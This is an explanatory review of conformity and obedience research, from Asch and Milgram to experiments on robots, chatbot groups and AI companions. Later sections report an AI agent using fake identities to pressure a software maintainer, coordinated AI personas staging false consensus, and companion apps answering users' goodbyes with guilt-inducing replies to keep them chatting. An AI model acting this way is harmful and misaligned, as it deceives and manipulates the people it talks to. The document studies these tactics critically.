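A partner's support did not build lasting resistance. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. Of 27 subjects, 18 had been completely independent until then, but once he switched they yielded about as often as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean. Asch also tried to find a mistake so obvious that nobody would go along with it, but a few people yielded even when the lines differed by seven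 inches.

### Believing the group and going along with it

When people take a group's view as evidence (informational influence), they normally end up believing it, according to a textbook (*Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*). People who only want the group's approval (normative influence) may go along without changing their beliefs.

Asch's interviews show that people's answers did not always match their beliefs. The men who thought the others were sheep still agreed with them. A few men became convinced that the majority was right but kept giving their own answers, because they felt obliged to report what they saw. An experimenter who only counted errors would have recorded these few as unaffected by the group.

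The error rates for groups of different sizes suggest that both kinds of influence were at work. A subject who trusted everyone's eyes as much as his own, and thought the others were judging independently, should have given in to just two opponents, since two accurate observers outweigh one. Yet the error rate with two opponents was only 13.6%. If he thought the whole row was copying the first man, seven opponents were no better evidence than one and should have had about the same effect, but the error rate was 3.6% with one opponent and 37% with seven. Subjects may have thought the others were partly independent, which would explain some of the gap, but those who openly suspected copying and still gave in must have had another reason.

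In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences experimentally. They had 101 New York University students judge Asch's lines in several situations. In the face-to-face version, the subject sat with three confederates. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons while lights showed what the other three had supposedly chosen. Each student went through the trials twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, and the majority was wrong 24 times in all.

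| Situation | Average errors out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Face to face | 7.1 (30%) |
| Anonymous | 5.9 (25%) |
| Anonymous, in a team competing for a prize | 12.5 (52%) |
| Face to face, after writing down one's own answer | 1.7 (7%) |
| Face to face, after writing and signing it for the experimenter | 2.5 (11%) |

Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the members of the five teams, out of 20, that made the fewest errors. Yet students in teams made more than twice as many errors as students who were not. Seven of the 15 students in teams said they had felt an obligation to the others, which nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition mentioned. They had no obvious reason to think their teammates' eyesight was any better, so the increase looks normative.

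Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. If the students knew that nobody could see who was answering, this suggests that most of the influence was informational. But Deutsch and Gerard admit that they failed to make the anonymity clear to many of the students, some of whom still thought the others could identify their answers. They expected that full anonymity would have reduced errors further.

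Asch also let subjects write their answers in private. Errors fell to 12.5%, according to Knowt's *Asch*, a set of study notes. That is about a third of the usual rate, and the drop is far larger than Deutsch and Gerard found. If both results are right, privacy removes between a sixth and two thirds of the effect. That range is too wide to tell which influence is larger.

In Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment, students who wrote down their answer before hearing the others made about three quarters fewer errors, even when they did not sign the paper and threw it away afterwards. The others' answers were equally informative whether or not students wrote first. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the drop to pressure to stay consistent with oneself, which offsets the pressure to agree. A simpler possibility is that having to write an answer made students look at the lines properly before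 anyone spoke.

Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer object to treating yielding as a simple failure. They argue that Asch's subjects were weighing truthfulness, trust in other people and solidarity with them. That would explain why so many alternated between the correct answer and the group's, for example by agreeing with the group four times out of 12 and telling the others the other eight times that they saw something different.

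### Later experiments, with money and politics

Asch's subjects were all white male American students, so other researchers have repeated the experiment many times elsewhere. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that used a similar line task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in collectivist countries than in individualist ones. The average error rate across 44 strict replications was 25%, well below Asch's figure.

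In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern in Switzerland and analyzed the answers of 202. Each student sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines. When the confederates gave wrong answers, which they did on six of the sets, students also answered wrongly 33% of the time. Franzen and Mader call this a perfect replication of Asch, though the rate is higher than the average across replications. Error rates on individual trials ranged from 10% to 47%. Some of the comparisons were deliberately difficult and nobody judged them alone, so a few of the errors may have been mistakes rather than conformity.

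Other students earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25%, eight percentage points lower. So a small payment weakened the influence of the group without removing it.

Paying people for correct answers helps distinguish normative from informational influence. It should weaken normative influence by giving people a reason to accept embarrassment, and strengthen informational influence by giving those who think the others may know better more reason to copy them. Robert Baron and colleagues found this pattern in 1996 when they asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen. The chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on an easy version of the task, but increased it on a difficult version. Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson paid 391 people online for correct answers to trivia questions and showed them the most popular answer to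 each. Larger payments made people follow the popular answer more often.

Franzen and Mader say that their result casts doubt on the experiments in which payment increased conformity. The findings seem compatible, though, because people can check the length of a line for themselves but usually can't check a trivia answer.

After the line task in the Swiss study, the same groups answered five political questions aloud. In some sessions the confederates said yes to the first question and no to the others, and in the rest they did the opposite.

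| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes when the group said yes | Said yes when the group said no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this 38% conformity and remark on how closely it matches the line experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the line figure compares people under pressure with a correct answer, while the political figure compares people pushed in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved opinion by about 19 points from where it would have been. No group answered these questions alone, so the actual size of each shift is unknown.

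An older study by Richard Crutchfield did have a group that answered alone. Of the 40 people in it, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of 50 people who saw that others agreed. That is a very large effect for a single instance of social pressure, though the samples were small.

The Swiss students who went along with the five strangers may have changed their minds or merely avoided an awkward moment. The study can't show how many did each, because the students answered in front of the group and the questionnaire they completed afterwards in separate rooms was designed to measure personality. The statements were also moderate ones that students may rarely have thought about, so the study doesn't show that five strangers can change a student's politics.

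That questionnaire was meant to find out who conforms. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict conformity in the sample as a whole. Only openness to experience did, with more open people conforming less, and Franzen and Mader want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. As with hypnosis scores, a personality test would be of little help to a persuader deciding whom to approach.

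### Groups of robots

If people conform partly because of what others will think, they should conform less to robots. Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues tested this in 2014 with four small humanoid robots that gave unanimous wrong answers about lines and the past tenses of verbs. People conformed to human actors who gave unanimous wrong answers, but not to the robots. In 2016 Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita synchronised the robots' movements, so that each one looked at its neighbours before answering, and still found no significant conformity.

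Children may conform to groups of robots more than adults do. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that adults resisted a group of robots in a line-judging task, while children often gave the same wrong answers as the robots.

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the line task discouraged conformity because people can see that the robots are wrong and have no particular reason to trust a robot's eyesight. The researchers replaced the lines with a game in which nobody can be sure of the answer. The player hears a word, such as "irony", and chooses which of six whimsical drawings best represents it. After seeing how many players picked each card, the player may change the choice. A video then reveals the supposedly correct card.

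Thirty people played 20 rounds with three toy-sized robots that had different names, voices and clothes. In six of the rounds, all three robots chose the same card, which was a reasonable choice but different from the player's. People who could see the robots' choices switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for a control group who could not see them.

The similarity that Salomons and colleagues note between their 29% and Asch's 37% is superficial. Asch's subjects gave up an answer that they could see was right. These players were guessing which drawing looked most like irony, and they changed their guess after learning that three other players had guessed differently, which might be sensible.

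Most of the evidence from the game points to informational influence. In one round all the players picked the same card, apparently because the answer seemed clear, and none switched. Players who switched and turned out to be right switched again in 55% of the next such rounds, compared with 29% for those who turned out to be wrong. More than half of those who were wrong never followed the robots again. Asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and none mentioned peer pressure.

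People who could see the robots' choices gave an average of 2.7 on a five-point question about feeling pressured, against 1.6 in the control group, and those with higher ratings switched more often. The study presents this as a sign of some peer pressure. However, it also describes the scale as running from 1 for agreement to 5 for disagreement, which would reverse the meaning, so it presumably contains an error. These secondary findings are all weak evidence because each group had only 15 people.

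### Groups of chatbots

A chatbot can give reasons as well as an answer, so a comparison between one chatbot and several has to keep the reasons the same. Tianqi Song and colleagues did this by having people discuss social issues with either one chatbot or several, with the same content in both cases. Those who talked with several felt more social pressure and moved further towards the chatbots' position. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* that the effect was strongest with three chatbots.

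This is the best evidence that a group of machines can influence people beyond the effect of the arguments alone, but it doesn't show that people stopped reasoning. Someone who thinks three chatbots reached a conclusion separately has more evidence for it than someone who has heard from only one. They may be wrong to think the chatbots reached it separately.

Lee and Lee ran a more elaborate experiment with 127 people in Britain and the United States. Each person joined a group chat with three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group discussed one question of value, such as whether online meetings are more efficient, and one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds.

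In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. In the diffusion condition, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. Researchers on minority influence, following the psychologist Serge Moscovici, have argued that a consistent dissenter changes minds more slowly but more deeply than a majority does. Lee and Lee wanted to see whether this applied to machines.

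On questions of value, the group's make-up had no detectable effect on how much people's opinions moved. On factual claims, opinions moved most in the majority condition. By the end, they had moved about 0.75 standard deviations more than in the minority condition and about 1.0 more than in the diffusion condition. Lee and Lee describe this as consistent with classic conformity.

The data don't fully support that description. These figures measure how far opinions moved in either direction, so a participant who became more certain that koalas are bears counts the same as one persuaded that they aren't. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, no two conditions differed reliably on either type of question at any point. The averages from their statistical model were in roughly the expected order. Across both questions, people facing a unanimous majority moved about 8 points against their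 starting position on the 100-point scale, those facing one opponent moved about 5, and those in the diffusion condition moved about 1 point the other way. A modest pull towards the majority is therefore possible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The design also can't separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments. Participants in the majority condition probably read more opposing arguments, because they faced three opposing agents while those in the minority condition faced one. A companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), suggests that agreement influences people independently of content, but Song's experiment supports that claim better than Lee and Lee's does.

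The companion paper is more useful on how people interpreted the group. Some participants checked the agents' claims and became more convinced of their original view. Others moved towards the agents, especially if they had been unsure to begin with, and others went back and forth. Their reactions depended a good deal on whether the agents seemed independent. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that someone was coordinating the agents, and resisted. In the minority condition, some dismissed the two agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. When agents changed sides without explaining why, some participants became more confident in the new majority and others became suspicious.

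The suspicious participants were right, because one model wrote for all three agents and its instructions fixed which side each agent took. The agents' agreement therefore deserved no more weight than a single opinion, and arguably less.

The chatbots had no detectable effect on answers to questions of value, whereas human strangers in the Swiss study had a large effect on political answers given aloud. People may not mind looking foolish in front of three chatbots, which would also fit the results of the robot game. However, Song's participants did report pressure, and they were discussing social issues. The two chatbot studies differ in their topics, measures and designs, and nobody has yet compared the influence of people and chatbots on the same political questions.

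Agreement among chatbots is weak evidence even when nobody has scripted it. Copies of one model share its mistakes, and different models may have learned the same errors from similar text. Models that can read each other's answers also influence one another. Min Choi and colleagues ran simulated debates between language models and found that neutral agents tended to side with a majority made up of more capable agents. If a user asks five AI agents to discuss a medical question and reach a verdict, the agents may therefore agree because they followed the first speaker, as Asch's subjects suspected the others in their group had done.

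### Faking agreement outside the laboratory

Asch needed half a dozen trained students to create a false majority for one person at a time, whereas software can create one for each of a million people and give every fake member a name and a posting history. In a 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned that swarms of coordinated AI personas could produce synthetic consensus, making an opinion look widely held when hardly anyone holds it. They did not measure the effect of such swarms.

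Lee and Lee describe two ways a group of AI agents might influence a user inside an ordinary product. In "consensus theatre", a system stages agreement among its own agents to steer the user towards a purchase or a vote. In "trust laundering", one agent introduces a plausible falsehood and the others cite it, so the user trusts it because it seems to have several sources. The patient with the grapefruit juice faces the same problem when four of his five advisers have read the same web page.

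Asch's results suggest that a small unanimous group can be enough to sway people, and that one visible dissenter would undo much of the effect, so whoever runs a false majority has a reason to drown out or remove anyone who disagrees. The robot game and the trivia experiment suggest that the risk is greatest when people can't check the answer themselves. People who notice the coordination may react against it, as some of Lee and Lee's participants did, but those participants had been told that they were talking to AI agents, and readers of an online forum usually get no such warning.

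In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project will accept. The maintainer refused. Several users asking for the same thing is normally some evidence that people want it, and turning them all down is uncomfortable, so the fake identities could exert both informational and normative influence. But a maintainer can also examine the request itself, much as Asch's subjects could look at the lines. This one refusal can't show how often such pressure fails, because a maintainer who took the accounts for real users and gave in would have had little reason to report it.

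## Obedience to authority and step-by-step requests

Obedience means doing what someone in a recognised position asks, often reluctantly. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, the confederates disagreed with the subject but never asked him to do anything. Most of what psychologists know about obedience goes back to experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

### Milgram's procedure

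*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports the first version, with 40 men from the New Haven area who had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who he thought was another volunteer, and the two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who would be the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

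The volunteer read out word pairs, tested the learner on them, and pressed a switch to shock him for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner received no shocks, but the volunteer had felt a real 45-volt shock and had little reason to doubt the machine. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter said to treat silence as a wrong answer.

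When a volunteer balked, the experimenter had four replies, and used each one only if the previous one had failed:

1. "Please continue", or "Please go on".
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram asked 14 psychology students how many people in a hundred would go to 450 volts, and their average guess was 1.2. Of the 40 men in his experiment, 26 did (65%). Of the 14 who refused, nine stopped at 300 or 315 volts, when the learner was pounding on the wall. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. They were plainly in conflict about what they were doing, which doesn't look much like influence that goes unnoticed.

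### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) assembles the results from his archive. The table gives a selection.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| Someone else presses the switches while the volunteer reads the words | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Learner pounds on the wall (the first version) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (63%) |
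| The same, with women as volunteers | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be phoned | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (3%) |

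Across the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, 43.6% of 740 volunteers did so, so most refused at some point. The famous 65% obedience rate also depends on a procedure that Milgram had tuned beforehand. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites historical research suggesting that he adjusted it repeatedly to get high rates of compliance.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the experimenter's direction mattered. When volunteers could set the level themselves, only one in 40 chose the highest, so those who reached it in the other conditions weren't taking an opportunity to hurt someone.

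Because ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication ended at 150 volts, the point at which the learner in Milgram's later versions first demands to be let out. In Milgram's comparable version, 33 of 40 people went past that point, and 26 of those 33 went all the way. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 (70%) showed that they would go on, and he stopped them there. If the same share of them had finished as in Milgram's study, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts. That figure is an extrapolation, and Burger had also screened out volunteers who seemed likely to find the experience distressing. A recent experiment with the same upper limit found more compliance. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people in the standard role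 pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts.

### Orders, reasons and the scientific cause

Milgram argued that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The popular idea of blind obedience comes from this explanation. The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's explanation is wrong. In their account, called engaged followership, people continue because they identify with the experimenter's scientific project and believe they are contributing to something worthwhile, and they stop when they identify more with the learner.

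The four replies offer a way to test the two views, because only the fourth is clearly an order. It worked worst, although it should work best if people obey orders blindly. In Burger's replication, 64% of people continued after the first reply, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth. Gibson (2019) reports in *Obedience without orders* that the experimenter used the fourth reply on 23 people in two of Milgram's own versions. Two of them gave further shocks, and only one went on to the end.

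One objection is that the fourth reply reached only people who had already resisted three times. In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney addressed this by giving each person only one of the replies. In an online study supposedly about neuroscience, they asked 100 volunteers to choose a negative word for each of 30 groups shown in photographs. The first was the Ku Klux Klan, for whom a negative word is easy to find, but the groups became steadily more pleasant, ending with a family walking in a park. After each photograph, the volunteers saw their assigned reply and buttons to continue or stop.

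| Reply shown after each photograph | Average photograph reached | Reached the last one | Filled in the final questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Please continue | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The appeal to the experiment worked best on all three measures. People given the order stopped earliest on average, but 11 of 25 finished, compared with 6 of 25 given the polite request, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are evidence against a reflex to obey commands, but they don't quite show that an order is the least effective thing to say.

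The study also doesn't establish that people were following science. Independent judges rated how far each reply referred to scientific requirements and how far it gave a justification, and the two ratings were perfectly correlated, so people may have just wanted a reason of any kind. Adding a fifth reply that gave an unscientific reason, such as "we can only use complete sets of answers", would help to separate these explanations. The questionnaire doesn't settle the question either. A third of the volunteers never filled it in, and those who did identified with the aims of the research but not much with the researchers.

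Other evidence on engaged followership is mixed. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged several of Milgram's versions with trained actors playing the volunteers, and found that those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. Birney, Reicher and colleagues, in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, varied the science that people thought they were helping, expecting them to do more for a prestigious field. The third of their four studies, with 382 people, found no significant difference between neuroscience and social science, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings*. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined the interviews Milgram held after his sessions and found that few people cited the scientific cause to explain what they had done. Gibson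 replies that the participants were justifying themselves to an interviewer, so their words are a poor guide to what they had been thinking during the sessions.

Gibson also argues that people can obey without being given orders. A laboratory, a man in a technician's coat and a row of switches make it clear enough what the volunteer is supposed to do. This seems right, and it limits what the failure of the fourth reply can prove, because an authority who has to say "you have no other choice" has already lost most of their authority. The evidence does rule out the crude version of blind obedience, in which a command is enough. The remaining explanation is some mixture of trust in the experimenter, belief in the research and reluctance to make a scene, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

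### A small request first, or a large one

Milgram's volunteers were asked to shock a stranger in steps of 15 volts, up to 450, so each decision was only whether to give slightly more than last time. Someone who has just given 285 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 300. Gradual escalation can't fully explain their obedience, since refusals clustered at the points where the learner protested. But other experiments have isolated the effect of making requests in sequence, with no authority involved.

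In the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request comes before a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments in 1966. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to answer eight questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours and classify everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. In a second experiment, 76% of residents who had agreed to put up a small sign about safe driving accepted a large, ugly one in the front yard two weeks later, compared with 17% of those whom nobody had asked before.

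The usual explanation is that people want to be consistent. After doing one favour, they come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things, and refusing the next request would contradict that self-image. The second experiment supports this explanation, because a different person made the second request and even a small first request about another cause raised agreement to nearly half.

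The door-in-the-face technique works the other way round, with a large request followed by a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders on one two-hour trip to the zoo, and 50% agreed. Among other students, 17% agreed when asked only about the zoo trip, and 25% agreed when they first heard about the larger commitment but weren't asked to make it.

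Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity: the requester seems to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one too. Alternatively, an afternoon at the zoo might just seem trivial next to two years of counselling. To test this, the researchers had a second person make the smaller request, which kept the contrast but removed the concession. Agreement fell by 45 percentage points to about 10%, below the rate when people were asked only about the zoo trip. The groups had only about 20 people each, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

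Pooled results show much smaller effects than the original studies did. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the foot-in-the-door research in 1983 and called the overall effect weak. Nearly half the studies found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Reviews from that period mostly put the correlation between using the technique and getting agreement at .1 to .2. In 2012, Thomas Feeley and colleagues estimated that the door-in-the-face technique had a correlation of about .13 with agreeing to a request and about .05 with carrying it out. The second correlation was too small to rule out chance. If half of all people agree, a correlation of .1 means that 55% agree when the technique is used and 45% when it isn't, an odds ratio of about 1.5. An effect of that size would help a charity making thousands of calls, but it wouldn't get many people to do something they strongly objected to.

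The door-in-the-face technique has held up in a close replication. In 2021 Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated Cialdini's zoo experiment in Germany and found very similar rates of agreement.

Both techniques increase agreement without adding a reason to agree to the target request. In 2019 Seungcheol Austin Lee and Yuhua Liang reported that a robot also got more people to agree to a larger request by making a small one first. A chatbot has even more opportunity to do this, because a conversation is already a series of small requests.

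### Orders from robots

In 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues tested whether people would obey a robot that told them to continue a pointless task. Participants renamed computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten to thousands. The experimenter was a man for some participants and a small humanoid robot for others. When people tried to stop, the experimenter urged them on with replies modelled on Milgram's. After 80 minutes, 12 of the 14 people with the human experimenter were still working (86%), compared with 6 of the 13 with the robot (46%). The robot had less authority than the man, but nearly half the people still did as it told them, though they knew they were free to leave. They may have been obeying the researchers who had put the robot there.

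In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they had come in through a main door with an exit sign over it and half had watched the robot get lost a few minutes earlier.

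That result may be less alarming than it sounds, because the robot pointed to a real exit, and people in a smoky corridor might reasonably suppose that an emergency robot knows something they don't. A small follow-up is more telling because the robot's advice was visibly bad. It directed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them, and two left by the main door. Six people are too few to show how common such deference is. No one received the same directions from a human guide or a printed sign, so the study can't show that robots are especially influential.

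### Wrong answers from a chatbot

People may adopt a chatbot's answer because of where it came from, even though the chatbot isn't ordering them to do anything. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

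In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

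The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got only 46% right. If people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done equally well, its wrong answers cut their success rate from 46% to about 19%. On that assumption, in every 100 consultations where the chatbot was wrong, it caused about 27 errors, and another 54 would have happened anyway. That is still a serious effect. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points, while their overall accuracy rose by only about five.

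In a later online experiment with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without these incentives. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Average with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
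| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 51% |
| Later experiment, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Later experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduced surrender, but one measure shows no sign of this. Wrong advice lowered the paid group's scores by 19 percentage points compared with working alone, and the unpaid group's by 12. The difference between those two drops could be due to chance. People given pay and feedback did better with or without the chatbot.

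### Reasonable trust and ignored errors

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be sensible. It makes sense when the adviser is right more often than the person would be alone. Copying every answer from a chatbot that is right half the time gives a score of about 50%. Even in an experiment rigged against them, that would be a small improvement for people who score 46% by themselves. People who can score 64% alone would do worse by copying, and on average the chatbot did not improve their scores.

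It also matters what people could have known. In the first experiment, nobody told them that the chatbot was unreliable, and ordinary chatbots are usually right about short puzzles. They could have found the errors by checking (a 10-cent ball makes the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20), but nothing drew attention to them. Their mistakes therefore show unchecked trust, and perhaps laziness, rather than deference in the face of visible error. The later experiment comes closer to such deference because it gave people feedback. Someone who had copied two wrong answers and learned that both were wrong had reason to be suspicious, yet people there still followed wrong advice in 58% of the cases where they asked for it. The clearest cases of people ignoring a visible warning are still the four who followed the robot towards the blocked doorway or waited beside it, and Milgram's 26 men, who had heard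 the learner pound on the wall and then go quiet.

Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender, so their data don't distinguish people who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from people who copied the number without reading further. The participants probably included both. To measure how much of the effect came from the argument and how much from trust in the machine, researchers could give some participants the wrong answer without the explanation, and others the same answer and explanation attributed to a stranger.

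## Attachment, flattery and emotional pressure from chatbots

The people who copied a chatbot's answers to short puzzles had used it for only a few minutes and had told it nothing about themselves, but other people go back to the same chatbot for months and talk about their marriages and fears. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked one for relationship advice. When people confide in a chatbot, affection, praise and the wish not to seem rude can also influence them.

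### What a continuing relationship might add

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister has belittled her since childhood. The chatbot can then base its advice on this, and if it stores past conversations, it can mention the sister again two months later, which may make the woman feel known. Warm replies encourage her to confide more and make it slightly awkward to disagree with the chatbot. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, similarly says that personal and emotionally meaningful chats encourage people to keep confiding, and that the chatbot may become a source of reassurance, companionship or guidance. The guide calls the evidence preliminary.

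Trust should then lower scrutiny, because checking takes effort and people tend to save it for sources they doubt. This could lead to what *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls belief offloading, in which people let an AI system form and uphold their beliefs for them, and this affects how they behave and what else they believe. For example, a woman who has let a chatbot decide whether her sister is cruel may stop answering her sister's calls.

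Each step is plausible, but the main experiments on the subject lasted minutes rather than months. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust concerns both morality and performance and varies between systems, people and situations. A user may be sure that a chatbot is kind and still doubt its accuracy. In Chan's robbery experiment, people who rated the chatbot as more trustworthy were not reliably more likely to form false memories.

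### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a simulated friend or partner, and most earn more money the longer people stay. Users often say goodbye to these companions, which gives the software a clear signal that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

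The researchers used a language model to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with a companion app and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. It was zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

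No human was saying goodbye in these 1,200 exchanges, although the paper's abstract describes them as "real farewells". On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Some of these are presumably fictional characters that users wrote to be dramatic, and a user who seeks out a possessive character may enjoy the possessiveness. The audit measured how often the apps produce such replies after a short chat with a new user, and a regular user's experience could be quite different.

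De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

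| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

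All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's claim that they raised engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent, which was close to zero after a plain farewell. The most effective reply kept them there 82 seconds longer.

Some of that extra time may have nothing to do with manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while each of the other replies leaves something to answer. A fairer comparison would include a harmless reply that also invites an answer, such as "Goodbye! What was the name of that book?", since that might keep people chatting too.

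Afterwards the participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had wanted to continue for fun. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed when Jessie had "one more thing" to say. Anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, which is consistent with people briefly telling the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the delay in leaving, although several of the chatbot's replies look designed to cause guilt.

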